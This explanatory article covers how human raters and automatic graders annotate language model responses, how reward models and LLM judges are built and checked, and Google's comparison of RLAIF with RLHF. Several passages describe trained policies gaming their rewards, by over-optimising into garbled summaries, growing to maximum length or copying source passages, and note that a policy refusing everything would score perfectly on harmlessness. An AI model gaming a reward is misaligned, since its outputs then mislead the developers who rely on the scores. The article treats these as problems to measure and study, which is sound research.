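# Human and automatic annotation of model responses for training, and how automatic annotations are checked

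## What response annotations are and how they train a model

A response annotation is a judgement about a language model's answer. Developers use these annotations to train or test models. An annotation might record which of two answers is better, or which sentence in an answer is false. Annotations come from human raters, who may be crowd workers, contractors or experts, and from automatic graders, which are programs that annotate responses without a person involved in each one.

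Developers need annotations because a new language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and a likely continuation is often a poor answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. The model continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Annotations supply the missing information about what people want from an answer. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. This difference explains much of the interest in automatic graders, but it doesn't show whether their labels are good.

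### One response, six annotations

Suppose a user has a recipe for four people that simmers 300 g of rice for 12 minutes, and asks what to change for ten. A model answers in three steps: each person gets 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g, ten people need 75 × 10 = 750 g, and the rice should simmer for 12 × 2.5 = 30 minutes. The arithmetic is correct, but 30 minutes would ruin the rice, since cooking time barely depends on the number of people. Another answer suggests 750 g, a larger pot and about 12 minutes.

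| Form | Annotation of the three-step answer |
|---|---|
| Preference label | The rival answer is better |
| Score | 3 out of 7 |
| Written comment | "Right amount of rice, but the time shouldn't grow with the guests. This will be mush." |
| Highlighted passage | "Simmer for 12 × 2.5 = 30 minutes", marked as an error |
| Step label | Step 1 correct, step 2 correct, step 3 wrong |
| Rubric check | States 750 g (5 points): yes. Keeps the time near 12 minutes (4 points): no. Suggests a larger pot (1 point): no. Gives an instruction that spoils the dish (−2 points): yes |

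A preference label is quick to give but carries very little information. It doesn't show, for example, that the amount of rice was right. A score adds a rough sense of how bad the answer is, although one rater's 3 may be another's 5. The comment gives the reason, but a training program cannot add up prose. Highlights and step labels locate the fault. A rubric, a list of criteria that often carry points, breaks the overall verdict into small yes-or-no questions, but it works only if its author included the right ones. For example, without the two lines about cooking time and spoiling the dish, this answer would earn 5 points out of 6.

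Projects often collect several forms of annotation at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the web page OpenAI's labelers used. A labeler first scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the responses to the prompt from best to worst.

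### From annotation to trained model

The simplest way to use annotations is to filter responses. A model writes many responses, a grader marks them, and the developer keeps the good ones for supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather reporting, filters responses this way in its first stage. A response qualifies if its final answer earns full credit from an automatic check, the server log contains a call to the tool the question required, and the output meets certain format requirements. The project keeps at most two qualifying responses per question, preferring those with fewer errors when running code, then those with fewer turns, then shorter ones. Its smaller model produced 1,801 responses with full credit and the required tool call, or 31.7% of its attempts, compared with 55.0% for the larger model. If a bad response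 passes the filter, the policy, which is the model being trained, learns to imitate it.

Imitation makes no use of the rejected responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) does: the policy writes responses, each gets a score, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scored higher. This takes far more scores than people can supply. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a run of one million summaries. So the researchers trained a substitute for the raters, a reward model, which learns from annotations to give any new response a score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model takes a post *x* and a summary *y* and returns a number *r*(*x*, *y*). Training makes this quantity as small as possible, on average over the comparisons:

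−log σ( *r*(*x*, preferred summary) − *r*(*x*, rejected summary) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two summaries have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one summary scores a point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73%. The same formula works for rankings, because a ranking can be split into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and then ran RL on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

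During RL the policy does not chase the reward model's score alone. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the finetuned model that the policy started as:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [ π<sub>RL</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>start</sub>(*y* | *x*) ]

Here π is the probability that each model gives to the summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. When OpenAI varied β, summaries improved at first, then got worse as training pushed the policy further towards high scores. For a post in which a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old for gymnastics, one over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Labelers also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned this preference, settling at the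 maximum length allowed.

A grader can also score each response directly during RL, without a reward model. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, do this with rubrics. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the sum of all the positive points. The rice answer would get (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. Their training method compares each reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so giving them all the same undeserved bonus would do no damage, but scoring one response above a better one would.

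The training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the annotations, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does.

### Kinds of automatic grader

The quickest grader to build is an LLM judge, which is a general language model plus a prompt that specifies what to assess. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, a widely used chat test. It instructs the model to compare two answers without regard to their order or length, explain its choice briefly, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. Such an instruction does not guarantee that the model will ignore order. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed pairs of answers to 21 judges in both orders. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage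 points of that. Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, chose one position about 69% of the time, and its choices were almost perfectly consistent from run to run. This is a systematic error, meaning one that a grader repeats on responses with a particular feature, so repeating the test cannot reveal it.

Reward models belong to a second kind of grader, which is trained on labelled examples. Some predict which response people would prefer, and others predict whether a final answer is correct or whether each step is sound. The labels can come from another model instead of people. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains small models on yes-or-no rubric verdicts from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and also tests them against GPT-4o's labels. A high score on that test therefore means that a small model's verdicts closely match GPT-4o's, including its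 mistakes.

A program can also compute a label from an outcome rather than an opinion, such as whether the final answer matches a known one or whether the code passes its tests. These labels are hard to dispute, but they cover only what the program checks. A program that searched the rice answer for "750" would pass it whatever the rest of the answer said.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. If that is right, the difference matters more than the number of errors, because random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of labels and systematic errors do not. But human raters have also made some striking systematic errors, so the rule doesn't always hold.

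### How developers organise human rating

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2*, an account of an earlier project, reports that labelers wanted to work fast and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied from the original. For its 2020 summarisation work, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. Researchers wrote detailed instructions, trained each labeler, answered questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement. Labelers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, with a shared pool of questions as a check. Where three people had judged the same pair, their majority choice matched the researchers' 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeler, so having two or three people rate each pair adds some accuracy but multiplies the cost.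 In 2022 the company used about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with researchers. For that project, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when annotating training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore correctly give the same response two different labels, and a grader that matched one would disagree with the other. Such labels also do not represent the preferences of people in general. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the resulting behaviour to the preferences of the company's labelers and researchers, and does not promise that it matches those of any broader group.

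### Measuring a grader against people

Researchers test a grader by comparing its labels with reference labels, usually human ones, for the same responses. In a hypothetical sample of 200 responses, people pass 124 and fail 76.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 112 | 30 | 142 |
| Grader fails | 12 | 46 | 58 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
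|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (112 + 46) / 200 | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.79 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) | about 0.53 |
| True positive rate: share of good responses that the grader passes | 112 / 124 | about 0.90 |
| False positive rate: share of bad responses that the grader passes | 30 / 76 | about 0.39 |
| Share of passed responses that are bad | 30 / 142 | about 21% |

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. People pass 62% of the responses and the grader passes 71%. If their labels were independent, both would pass 0.62 × 0.71 = 44% of responses and both would fail 0.38 × 0.29 = 11%, so they would agree on 55% by chance. Kappa is the actual agreement above 55%, divided by the remaining 45 points. A program that passed everything would agree with people 62% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

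An agreement rate of 79% is unremarkable by published standards. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies in which agreement with experts ranges from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Kappa is usually lower than raw agreement. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa there. Their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, so chance does not explain the whole gap. A grader's kappa should also be compared with the kappa between people, because people's own disagreement limits how high the grader's can go. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI responses, had two people label each of 90 responses. Their kappa with each other was 0.76, and the LLM judge's kappa with them was 0.71.

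Agreement and kappa don't show whether a grader tends to pass bad responses or fail good ones. The grader in the table is lenient, and 30 of its 42 mistakes are bad responses that it passed. It would also give a pass rate of 71% where people find 62%, though a small human-labelled sample can correct that average. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to legal questions, uses a strict grader. It agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, and nearly all its mistakes were good answers that it failed, often because they were correct but underspecified. The published percentages give it a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.03. The strict grader is much better for filtering finetuning examples. It discards some good answers, but little more than 1% of those it keeps are bad, compared with 21% for the lenient grader.

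That 21% depends on how many of the responses were good to begin with. If the lenient grader kept the same two rates on harder prompts, where only 40 of 200 responses are good, it would pass about 36 good responses and 63 bad ones, so nearly two thirds of the responses it passed would be bad. The rates are also uncertain. The false positive rate of 0.39 was estimated from 76 bad responses, so it has a margin of error of roughly 0.11 either way.

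The table also doesn't show which 30 bad responses got through. If they are random, they may have little effect on training. If they are all long and confident, a policy trained with RL will learn to write long, confident responses. This may be part of why agreement only loosely predicts training results. Plesner and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with different graders, then had three stronger language models mark the results. The model scored 0.37 when trained with GPT oss 20B as its grader and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with those same three reference models. Agreement still matters somewhat, because very weak graders did harm the results.

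## Google's comparison of AI and human preference labels

Agreement with people only loosely predicts training results, so a more telling test of AI labels is to train one policy on them and another on human labels, then have people compare the answers. Anthropic came close to this experiment in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. A model answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke bad advice, criticised its answers using a written principle, and rewrote them. Anthropic finetuned the model on the rewritten answers. The finetuned model then produced pairs of answers, and a language model picked the better of each pair according to one of about ten principles. Anthropic mixed these picks with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran RL.

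Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. But the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI labelling, because only the new assistant had also learned from rewritten answers, and the judging instructions put the other at a disadvantage. The crowdworkers who supplied the human harm labels had tended to reward evasive answers, whereas Anthropic told the people judging the finished assistants to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

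In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) removed most of these differences. They started from pairs of responses that people had already labelled: 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's project, and more than 40,000 pairs each of helpful and harmless dialogue from Anthropic. A language model labelled the same pairs. The researchers then trained one reward model on the language model's labels and another on the human labels, and used each to train a copy of the same small policy, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

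### How PaLM 2 labelled a pair

The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger general model that Google had not trained for this task. Its prompt began with instructions, sometimes followed by a few worked examples, then gave the post and two candidate summaries, and ended with "Preferred Summary=". The longer version of the instructions defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for human raters would. Google took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word and rescaled them to add up to 1. The resulting scores show how strong the preference is as well as which summary is preferred, so 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other indicates a weak preference.

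The order of the summaries affected the labels. When Google swapped them, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position again for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which Google also tried as a labeller, did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. To offset this, Google ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For example, if the labeller gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the final label is 0.65, a mild preference for A. A labeller that responded only to position might give 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5. A label of 0.5 gives the reward model no information about which summary is better, but it also doesn't train the model to prefer the wrong one.

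Some newer projects discard inconsistent verdicts instead. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a small study of artificial-sounding prose, trained only on the about 80–83% of pairs where the judge made the same choice in both orders. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, apply a stricter filter when training a judge of answers about images. They build pairs in which one answer is probably worse, for example by changing details in a caption, and keep the judge's reasoning only when the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Four rounds of training on this reasoning raised the judge's score on one benchmark from 0.38 to over 0.5 without any human preference labels. The judge hardly improved on the safety questions of a second benchmark, perhaps because altered captions contain few examples of harmful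 advice. Unlike averaging, filtering also removes the pairs that a judge can't settle. These are probably the close ones, so the training data loses its finest distinctions.

Google also tried asking the labeller for an explanation before its verdict. The labeller wrote a few sentences comparing the summaries, and Google added this text to the prompt before having it produce the probabilities. This usually helped a little, even though the explanations weren't always right. In one example, the labeller criticised a summary for a claim it didn't contain, that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college. Adding worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them cut agreement with people on summaries to 69.8%. With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpful pairs and 72.1% of harmless pairs. The simplest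 prompt was at most about three points worse. The size of the labeller mattered far more, since PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with the human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs.

The reward model learned from the probabilities themselves, which researchers call soft labels. If *p* is the probability that the first response is better, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reward model's scores, training minimises:

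−*p* log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) − (1 − *p*) log σ(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

With *p* = 1, this is the formula OpenAI used for human labels. With *p* = 0.65, the expression is smallest when σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) = 0.65, which means a gap of log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points. Training on an uncertain label therefore moves the scores toward a small gap, while training on a definite label keeps widening it. The human labels in Google's comparison were all definite, so the two reward models were trained on labels that differed slightly in form as well as in source.

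Lee and colleagues also tested direct scoring, a variant without a reward model. During RL, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10, and Google averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gave probabilities of 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score would be 7.1, which Google then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A general judge doesn't go out of date as a reward model does, because it never depended on the starting policy's responses, but it has to run throughout training. With Extra-Small as the judge in both cases, evaluators preferred summaries from direct scoring to those from the usual method 60% of the time.

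### What human evaluators preferred

Google showed evaluators about 2,000 posts and conversations, each with responses from several policies. Three people ranked each set of responses without ties. The baseline was the finetuned model that both policies started from.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
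| RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Because many answers in the harmless dialogue task were equally safe, evaluators judged each answer separately. They found 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. This was the only task on which AI and human labels produced a statistically significant difference. But the measure ignores helpfulness, and a policy that refused every request would score 100%, so RLAIF's higher score doesn't show that its answers were better overall.

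Adjusting for length removed more than half of the summarization policies' apparent gain over the baseline, whether they were trained on AI or human labels. The RLAIF and RLHF policies wrote summaries averaging 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. Google fitted a curve relating the ratio of two responses' lengths to the chance that evaluators preferred one of them, then used it to predict the preference rate at equal lengths. RLAIF's advantage over the baseline fell from 21 points above an even split to 9, and RLHF's fell from 23 to 11. The adjustment may overcorrect, because a longer summary can be better if it covers more of the post. Google also tried a fourth collection of human preferences, from Stanford, but neither method produced a meaningful improvement on it after the same correction.

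The policies did equally well even though the reward models did not. On pairs that neither had seen, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with people's preferences 79.3% of the time for summaries and 76.0% for helpful dialogue, compared with 74.2% and 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels. This gap may not have carried over to the policies because the people who judged them were not the people who supplied the original labels, so matching the original labels closely mattered less than it seems. In another experiment, the reward model's accuracy seemed an even poorer guide to the policy's quality. Labels from the simplest summary prompt produced a more accurate reward model than labels from the best prompt, 77.9% against 74.2%, yet evaluators preferred the policy trained with the best prompt's labels 59% of the time.

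AI labels were also much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 per pair at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including running each pair in both orders, while a human label from Google's own annotation service cost $0.67. They based the human figure on 304 words of reading at about 11 cents per 50 words. They left out the cost of training raters or hiring experts, as well as the cost of setting up the AI labelling. Lambert has more recently estimated a much wider gap.

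Google then trained a reward model on human and AI labels together, but this did not improve the results. The resulting policy beat the baseline on 71% of summaries, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone in the same experiment. The difference was not statistically significant.

### How much the tie proves

Google's evaluators could not tell the two policies apart by quality, but this does not show that the two label sources are equally good. If 500 of the 2,000 posts and conversations went to one comparison, a 50% win rate would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The policy was also the smallest PaLM 2 model in the study. It may have been too limited to use any finer distinctions in the human labels, and a reward model of the same size may have missed them too. Summaries of Reddit posts are also easy to judge, since everything the labeller needs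 is in the prompt. The experiment did not test answers that require specialist knowledge or a search for facts, and Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts for medicine, law and employment.

The labeller's 78% agreement with human raters on summaries can't be fairly compared with the 73–77% agreement that OpenAI found among people. Lee and colleagues make this comparison and judge that the labeller does well, but they tested it only on pairs where the human rater had expressed high confidence. Those pairs are presumably easier, and people would probably agree on them more than 77% of the time. The filter affected only the test of agreement; the reward models were trained on all the pairs, so the evaluators' verdict on the final policies stands.

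An AI judge also helped choose the policies that people saw, which complicates the comparison. For each method, Google took four candidates from different points in training, had a language model compare them with the baseline, and looked at a dozen examples by hand. The RLHF policy therefore also depended partly on AI feedback, but only in the choice among these four candidates.

### A weak teacher and a strong judge

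Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, question what policies gain from AI feedback. At the time, developers of many open models finetuned them on answers from GPT-3.5, then had the stronger GPT-4 label pairs of answers for preference training. Any improvement from the preference training might simply come from access to GPT-4, which the developers could have used to write the finetuning answers instead.

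To test this, Sharma and colleagues trained several open models in different ways on the same prompts. In the usual recipe, they finetuned a model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it on GPT-4's preferences for the rest with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model. For most models, this raised the win rate in an automatic chat test by more than 10 points over finetuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But finetuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without preference labels, did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the finetuning answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The test even favoured AI feedback, because GPT-4 also marked the final answers, using the same prompt template as in training.

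A simulation with 100 possible actions illustrates why imitating a teacher can work better than training on preference labels. The teacher's actions rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference labels on pairs of the student's actions can steer the student towards the better ones, but they can't reward actions that it almost never tries. The student learns those actions directly by copying the teacher.

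This objection fits part of Google's result well. Google's summarisation baseline was trained on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. Evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to these originals 79% of the time, so the baseline's training data was weak, and PaLM 2 Large was a much stronger judge. Google did not publish the obvious comparison with a small model finetuned on summaries written by PaLM 2 Large. Such a model might have achieved much of the 71% win rate over the baseline without any preference labels.

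The tie between RLAIF and RLHF still holds, because both policies started from the same baseline and had the same weak teacher. One of the gains over the baseline also holds. In the direct-scoring experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge was exactly the same model as the starting policy, so no stronger model was involved, and evaluators still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. Google did not correct that figure for length, which makes the example less clear.

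Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their finding to human feedback. People often find it hard to write an excellent answer but fairly easy to recognise one, so their preferences can add a lot to the example answers they write. For a language model, writing an answer can take less computation than comparing two, because it has to read both to compare them. The paper's evidence comes from AI judges and from models that are now several generations old, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. The missing comparison is still easy to add, and without it a study of AI feedback can't show that the feedback itself caused the gain.

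### Sending only some pairs to people

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still cites Google's experiment for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. Newer work is mostly about which pairs a person needs to see.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label every pair, and trains a reward model on the results. For each pair, it then subtracts the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o rejected from the score for the response GPT-4o chose. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned, while a gap near or below zero means the label doesn't fit and may be wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most suspicious pairs to people. It repeats this for several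 rounds, giving the human labels extra weight each time.

Xu and colleagues compared label sources by using DPO to train policies on data from the same two projects Google had used. They measured how often each policy beat a finetuned baseline, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels, with GPT-4o as the automatic labeller | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with 6–7% of pairs chosen at random for people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
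| AI, with 6–7% of pairs targeted for people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On summaries, AI labels came within a point of human labels, much as in Google's study. On dialogue, human labels improved on the baseline but AI labels did not. This suggests that the tie depends on the task and the labeller, though it doesn't straightforwardly refute Google's human evaluation because the judge here was another language model. Targeting also beat labelling everything by hand, which Xu and colleagues attribute to removing noisy human labels.

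There are two reasons to be careful with the 6–7%. First, reward models trained with this method matched human preferences on about 90% of test pairs, whereas Google's reward models, trained entirely on human labels, reached 72–79% on data from the same sources. The two tests were almost certainly not equally difficult, and a small number of human labels may help less when people disagree more. Second, the method looks for labels that break the pattern. If GPT-4o consistently preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn that preference too, and the affected labels would look safe. Xu and colleagues do show people a sample of the high-confidence pairs, but it is less than 0.1% of the pairs and is meant to catch gross misunderstandings.

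Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human and model labelling on a much larger scale. They selected 26 million preference pairs from an existing 40 million to train a family of reward models. Human raters first checked a small set of pairs carefully. The researchers then trained a reward model on LLM-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. The lower the probability it gave the correct preference, the more similar unlabelled pairs the system retrieved, from eight at 0.5 or below to one at 0.9. A group of language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, the rest of the selection ran without people.

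In a test of one round of this process, Liu and colleagues found that filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, whereas human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate experiment, raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, which is too small to separate from chance differences between the sets of pairs. Giving raters a language model's notes on what a good answer would need brought the gain to 1.1 points. The full procedure, in which raters had to look up facts and have code run, and could consult other language models, brought it to 3.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from the checking. A language model with the same search engine and code tools might have closed some of the gap with human raters, but the experiment didn't include one. The scores measure reward models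 and are weaker evidence about the policies one could train with them.

Later work also suggests that combining human and AI labels can help, although Google saw no gain from mixing them. If a language model makes the same mistake across a million pairs, its labels can outweigh those in a smaller human set. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses the human labels to correct the AI ones, which produces better policies than simply mixing the two. *ABC-Align* (2026) takes a similar approach, but cites a proof that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, an unbiased correction can at best halve the number of trusted labels required, however many AI labels are available. This limit matters most for developers of the strongest models, who may not have a better judge.

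In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model trained on human preferences for routine scoring and call a slower language model only when the reward model is uncertain. They report that strong LLM judges handle unfamiliar inputs better, which is where Google's approach of training a reward model once and leaving it fixed is weakest.

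These results don't show what the largest developers do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad shift away from human judgements of individual responses, especially in mathematics and code, where programs can check the outcome. The shift is less clear for preference data. Lambert writes that academic studies find AI labels comparable to human ones, but that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Interconnects' *frontier model post training* estimates, partly from rumour, that Meta spent at least $10–20 million on such data for a single model. Lambert also notes that the mix of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unknown.

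## Written comments and highlighted passages, by people and by GPT-4o

A written comment or a highlighted passage can give the reason for a preference, which a preference label leaves out. But a training program can't use a comment until someone turns it into a reward or a better response. The quality of these annotations is also hard to check, because two careful raters may criticise different things in the same response.

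### What people's comments cost and added

Much of the work on comments uses SLF5K, a set of 5,000 Reddit posts with human criticism of model-written summaries. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected the criticism for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They recruited experienced annotators through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. During a trial period, they compared the candidates' choices between summaries with their own and read the candidates' comments, then kept 31 people. For each post, one annotator chose the better of two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary.

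When choosing between two summaries for each of ten posts, 17 annotators agreed with the researchers 81.0% of the time and with one another 70% of the time. The researchers relied on reading the comments to check them. On average, annotators took 61.5 seconds to choose between summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a comment and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary, so a comment took about three times as long as a choice and almost as long as an ideal summary.

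To train on the comments, the researchers gave a GPT-3-based model each summary with its comment and had it write five new versions. The same model picked the version that best followed the comment, and the researchers finetuned GPT-3 on the picks. Evaluators preferred one of the five, chosen at random, to the original summary 63.9% of the time. They preferred a rewrite made without the comment to the original 59.4% of the time, so about two thirds of the gain over 50% came from rewriting alone. The comments had a clearer effect on whether the model fixed the faults they described. It did so in 49.6% of rewrites when it was given the comment and 30.8% when it wasn't.

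The finetuned model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model finetuned on the annotators' ideal summaries, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a reward model trained on the quick choices between summaries to pick the best of 64 beat every finetuned model, but generating 64 summaries for each post takes a lot of compute. Combining the two methods raised the win rate to 50.8%, about even with the human-written summaries.

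### Marking the shortest wrong passage

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had 15 workers highlight errors in answers based on Wikipedia passages. They selected the workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualifying task. They told workers to make each highlight "as short as possible", limit it to one piece of information, and label it as irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable or incoherent. Missing information can't be highlighted in an answer, so workers marked the sentences in the passages that the answer should have used.

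When two workers annotated the same 300 answers, they seldom drew the same boundaries around errors. But they agreed on whether a clause contained anything irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent for 83% of clauses, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences. About half the clauses in the training data had one of the first three problems, so chance agreement would be near 50%, and 83% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.66. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models to judge whole clauses and sentences instead of exact words.

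The researchers trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 after every clause, the accuracy model did the same after every sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer. Evaluators found fewer errors of each type in the resulting policy's answers than in those of a policy trained on preferences. Overall, they preferred the new policy's answer in 61 of 200 comparisons and the other's in 49, with the rest tied. That difference could easily be chance. A reward model for a single type of error is easy to exploit without others to counteract it. When the researchers removed the relevance model in a further experiment, the policy copied more and more of the passages, and its answers became about three quarters longer.

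### GPT-4o's critiques as rewards for single words

In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to annotate the SLF5K summaries. The prompt tells GPT-4o to first consider what a summary captures, omits and gets wrong, then write a one-paragraph critique and quote up to two good phrases and up to two poor ones. The critique must support each quoted phrase. In one example, a summary is criticized for omitting the writer's fear of having a manuscript rejected. The good phrase is "200 page unpublished novel", and the poor ones are "first time author" and "finding a good editor".

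A program finds each quotation in the summary and gives every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, a reward δ:

δ = +1 in a good phrase, −1 in a poor phrase, and 0 everywhere else

If every word in the example were one token, four tokens would get +1 and seven would get −1. RL then makes each token more or less likely according to its advantage, which adds up the rewards from that token onwards and gives less weight to distant ones. Leaving out the drift penalty and an adjustment for the reward the policy was expected to get, the advantage of token *t* is:

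*A*<sub>t</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + 0.95 δ<sub>t+1</sub> + 0.95² δ<sub>t+2</sub> + …

A typical setting is 0.95. If the summary got a single score at the end, a token 20 places earlier would receive only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of it, and training would encourage or discourage good and poor phrases alike. With separate rewards, training can encourage one phrase and discourage another in the same summary.

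This method handles omissions badly. The critique in the example is about a missing fact, which has no tokens to penalise, so the penalty falls on "first time author", a phrase that may well be accurate. This is allowed because, under the prompt, a phrase is poor if more important content could replace it. The policy learns to avoid the phrase, but the rewards don't indicate what to write instead. This probably matters for most of the dataset, since 77% of the human comments that Scheurer and colleagues collected were about coverage.

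During RL, a smaller reward model annotates responses instead of GPT-4o. This model, based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on GPT-4o's annotations, writes a critique of each new response and picks out phrases from it. Wang and colleagues removed phrases that weren't real quotations, which made up 1.3% of the total for summaries. They also found that GPT-4o had marked 58% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, and that the reward model marked only 43% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor.

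Three people with relevant expertise then judged 100 of the reward model's annotations for each task. They accepted 86% for summaries, 82% for general questions and 94% for code. These percentages measure the quality of the reward model's annotations, not GPT-4o's original labels. Wang and colleagues report an error rate below 3% for GPT-4o, but they don't explain how they measured it.

The results on summaries use ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a human-written one.

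| Training method on SLF5K | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 0.195 |
| RL with a reward for about 70% of tokens | 0.196 |
| Finetuning on rewrites, the method of Scheurer and colleagues | 0.259 |
| RL with one score per summary | 0.262 |
| Text2Grad, GPT-4o labels without reasoning first | 0.275 |
| Text2Grad, human feedback | 0.286 |
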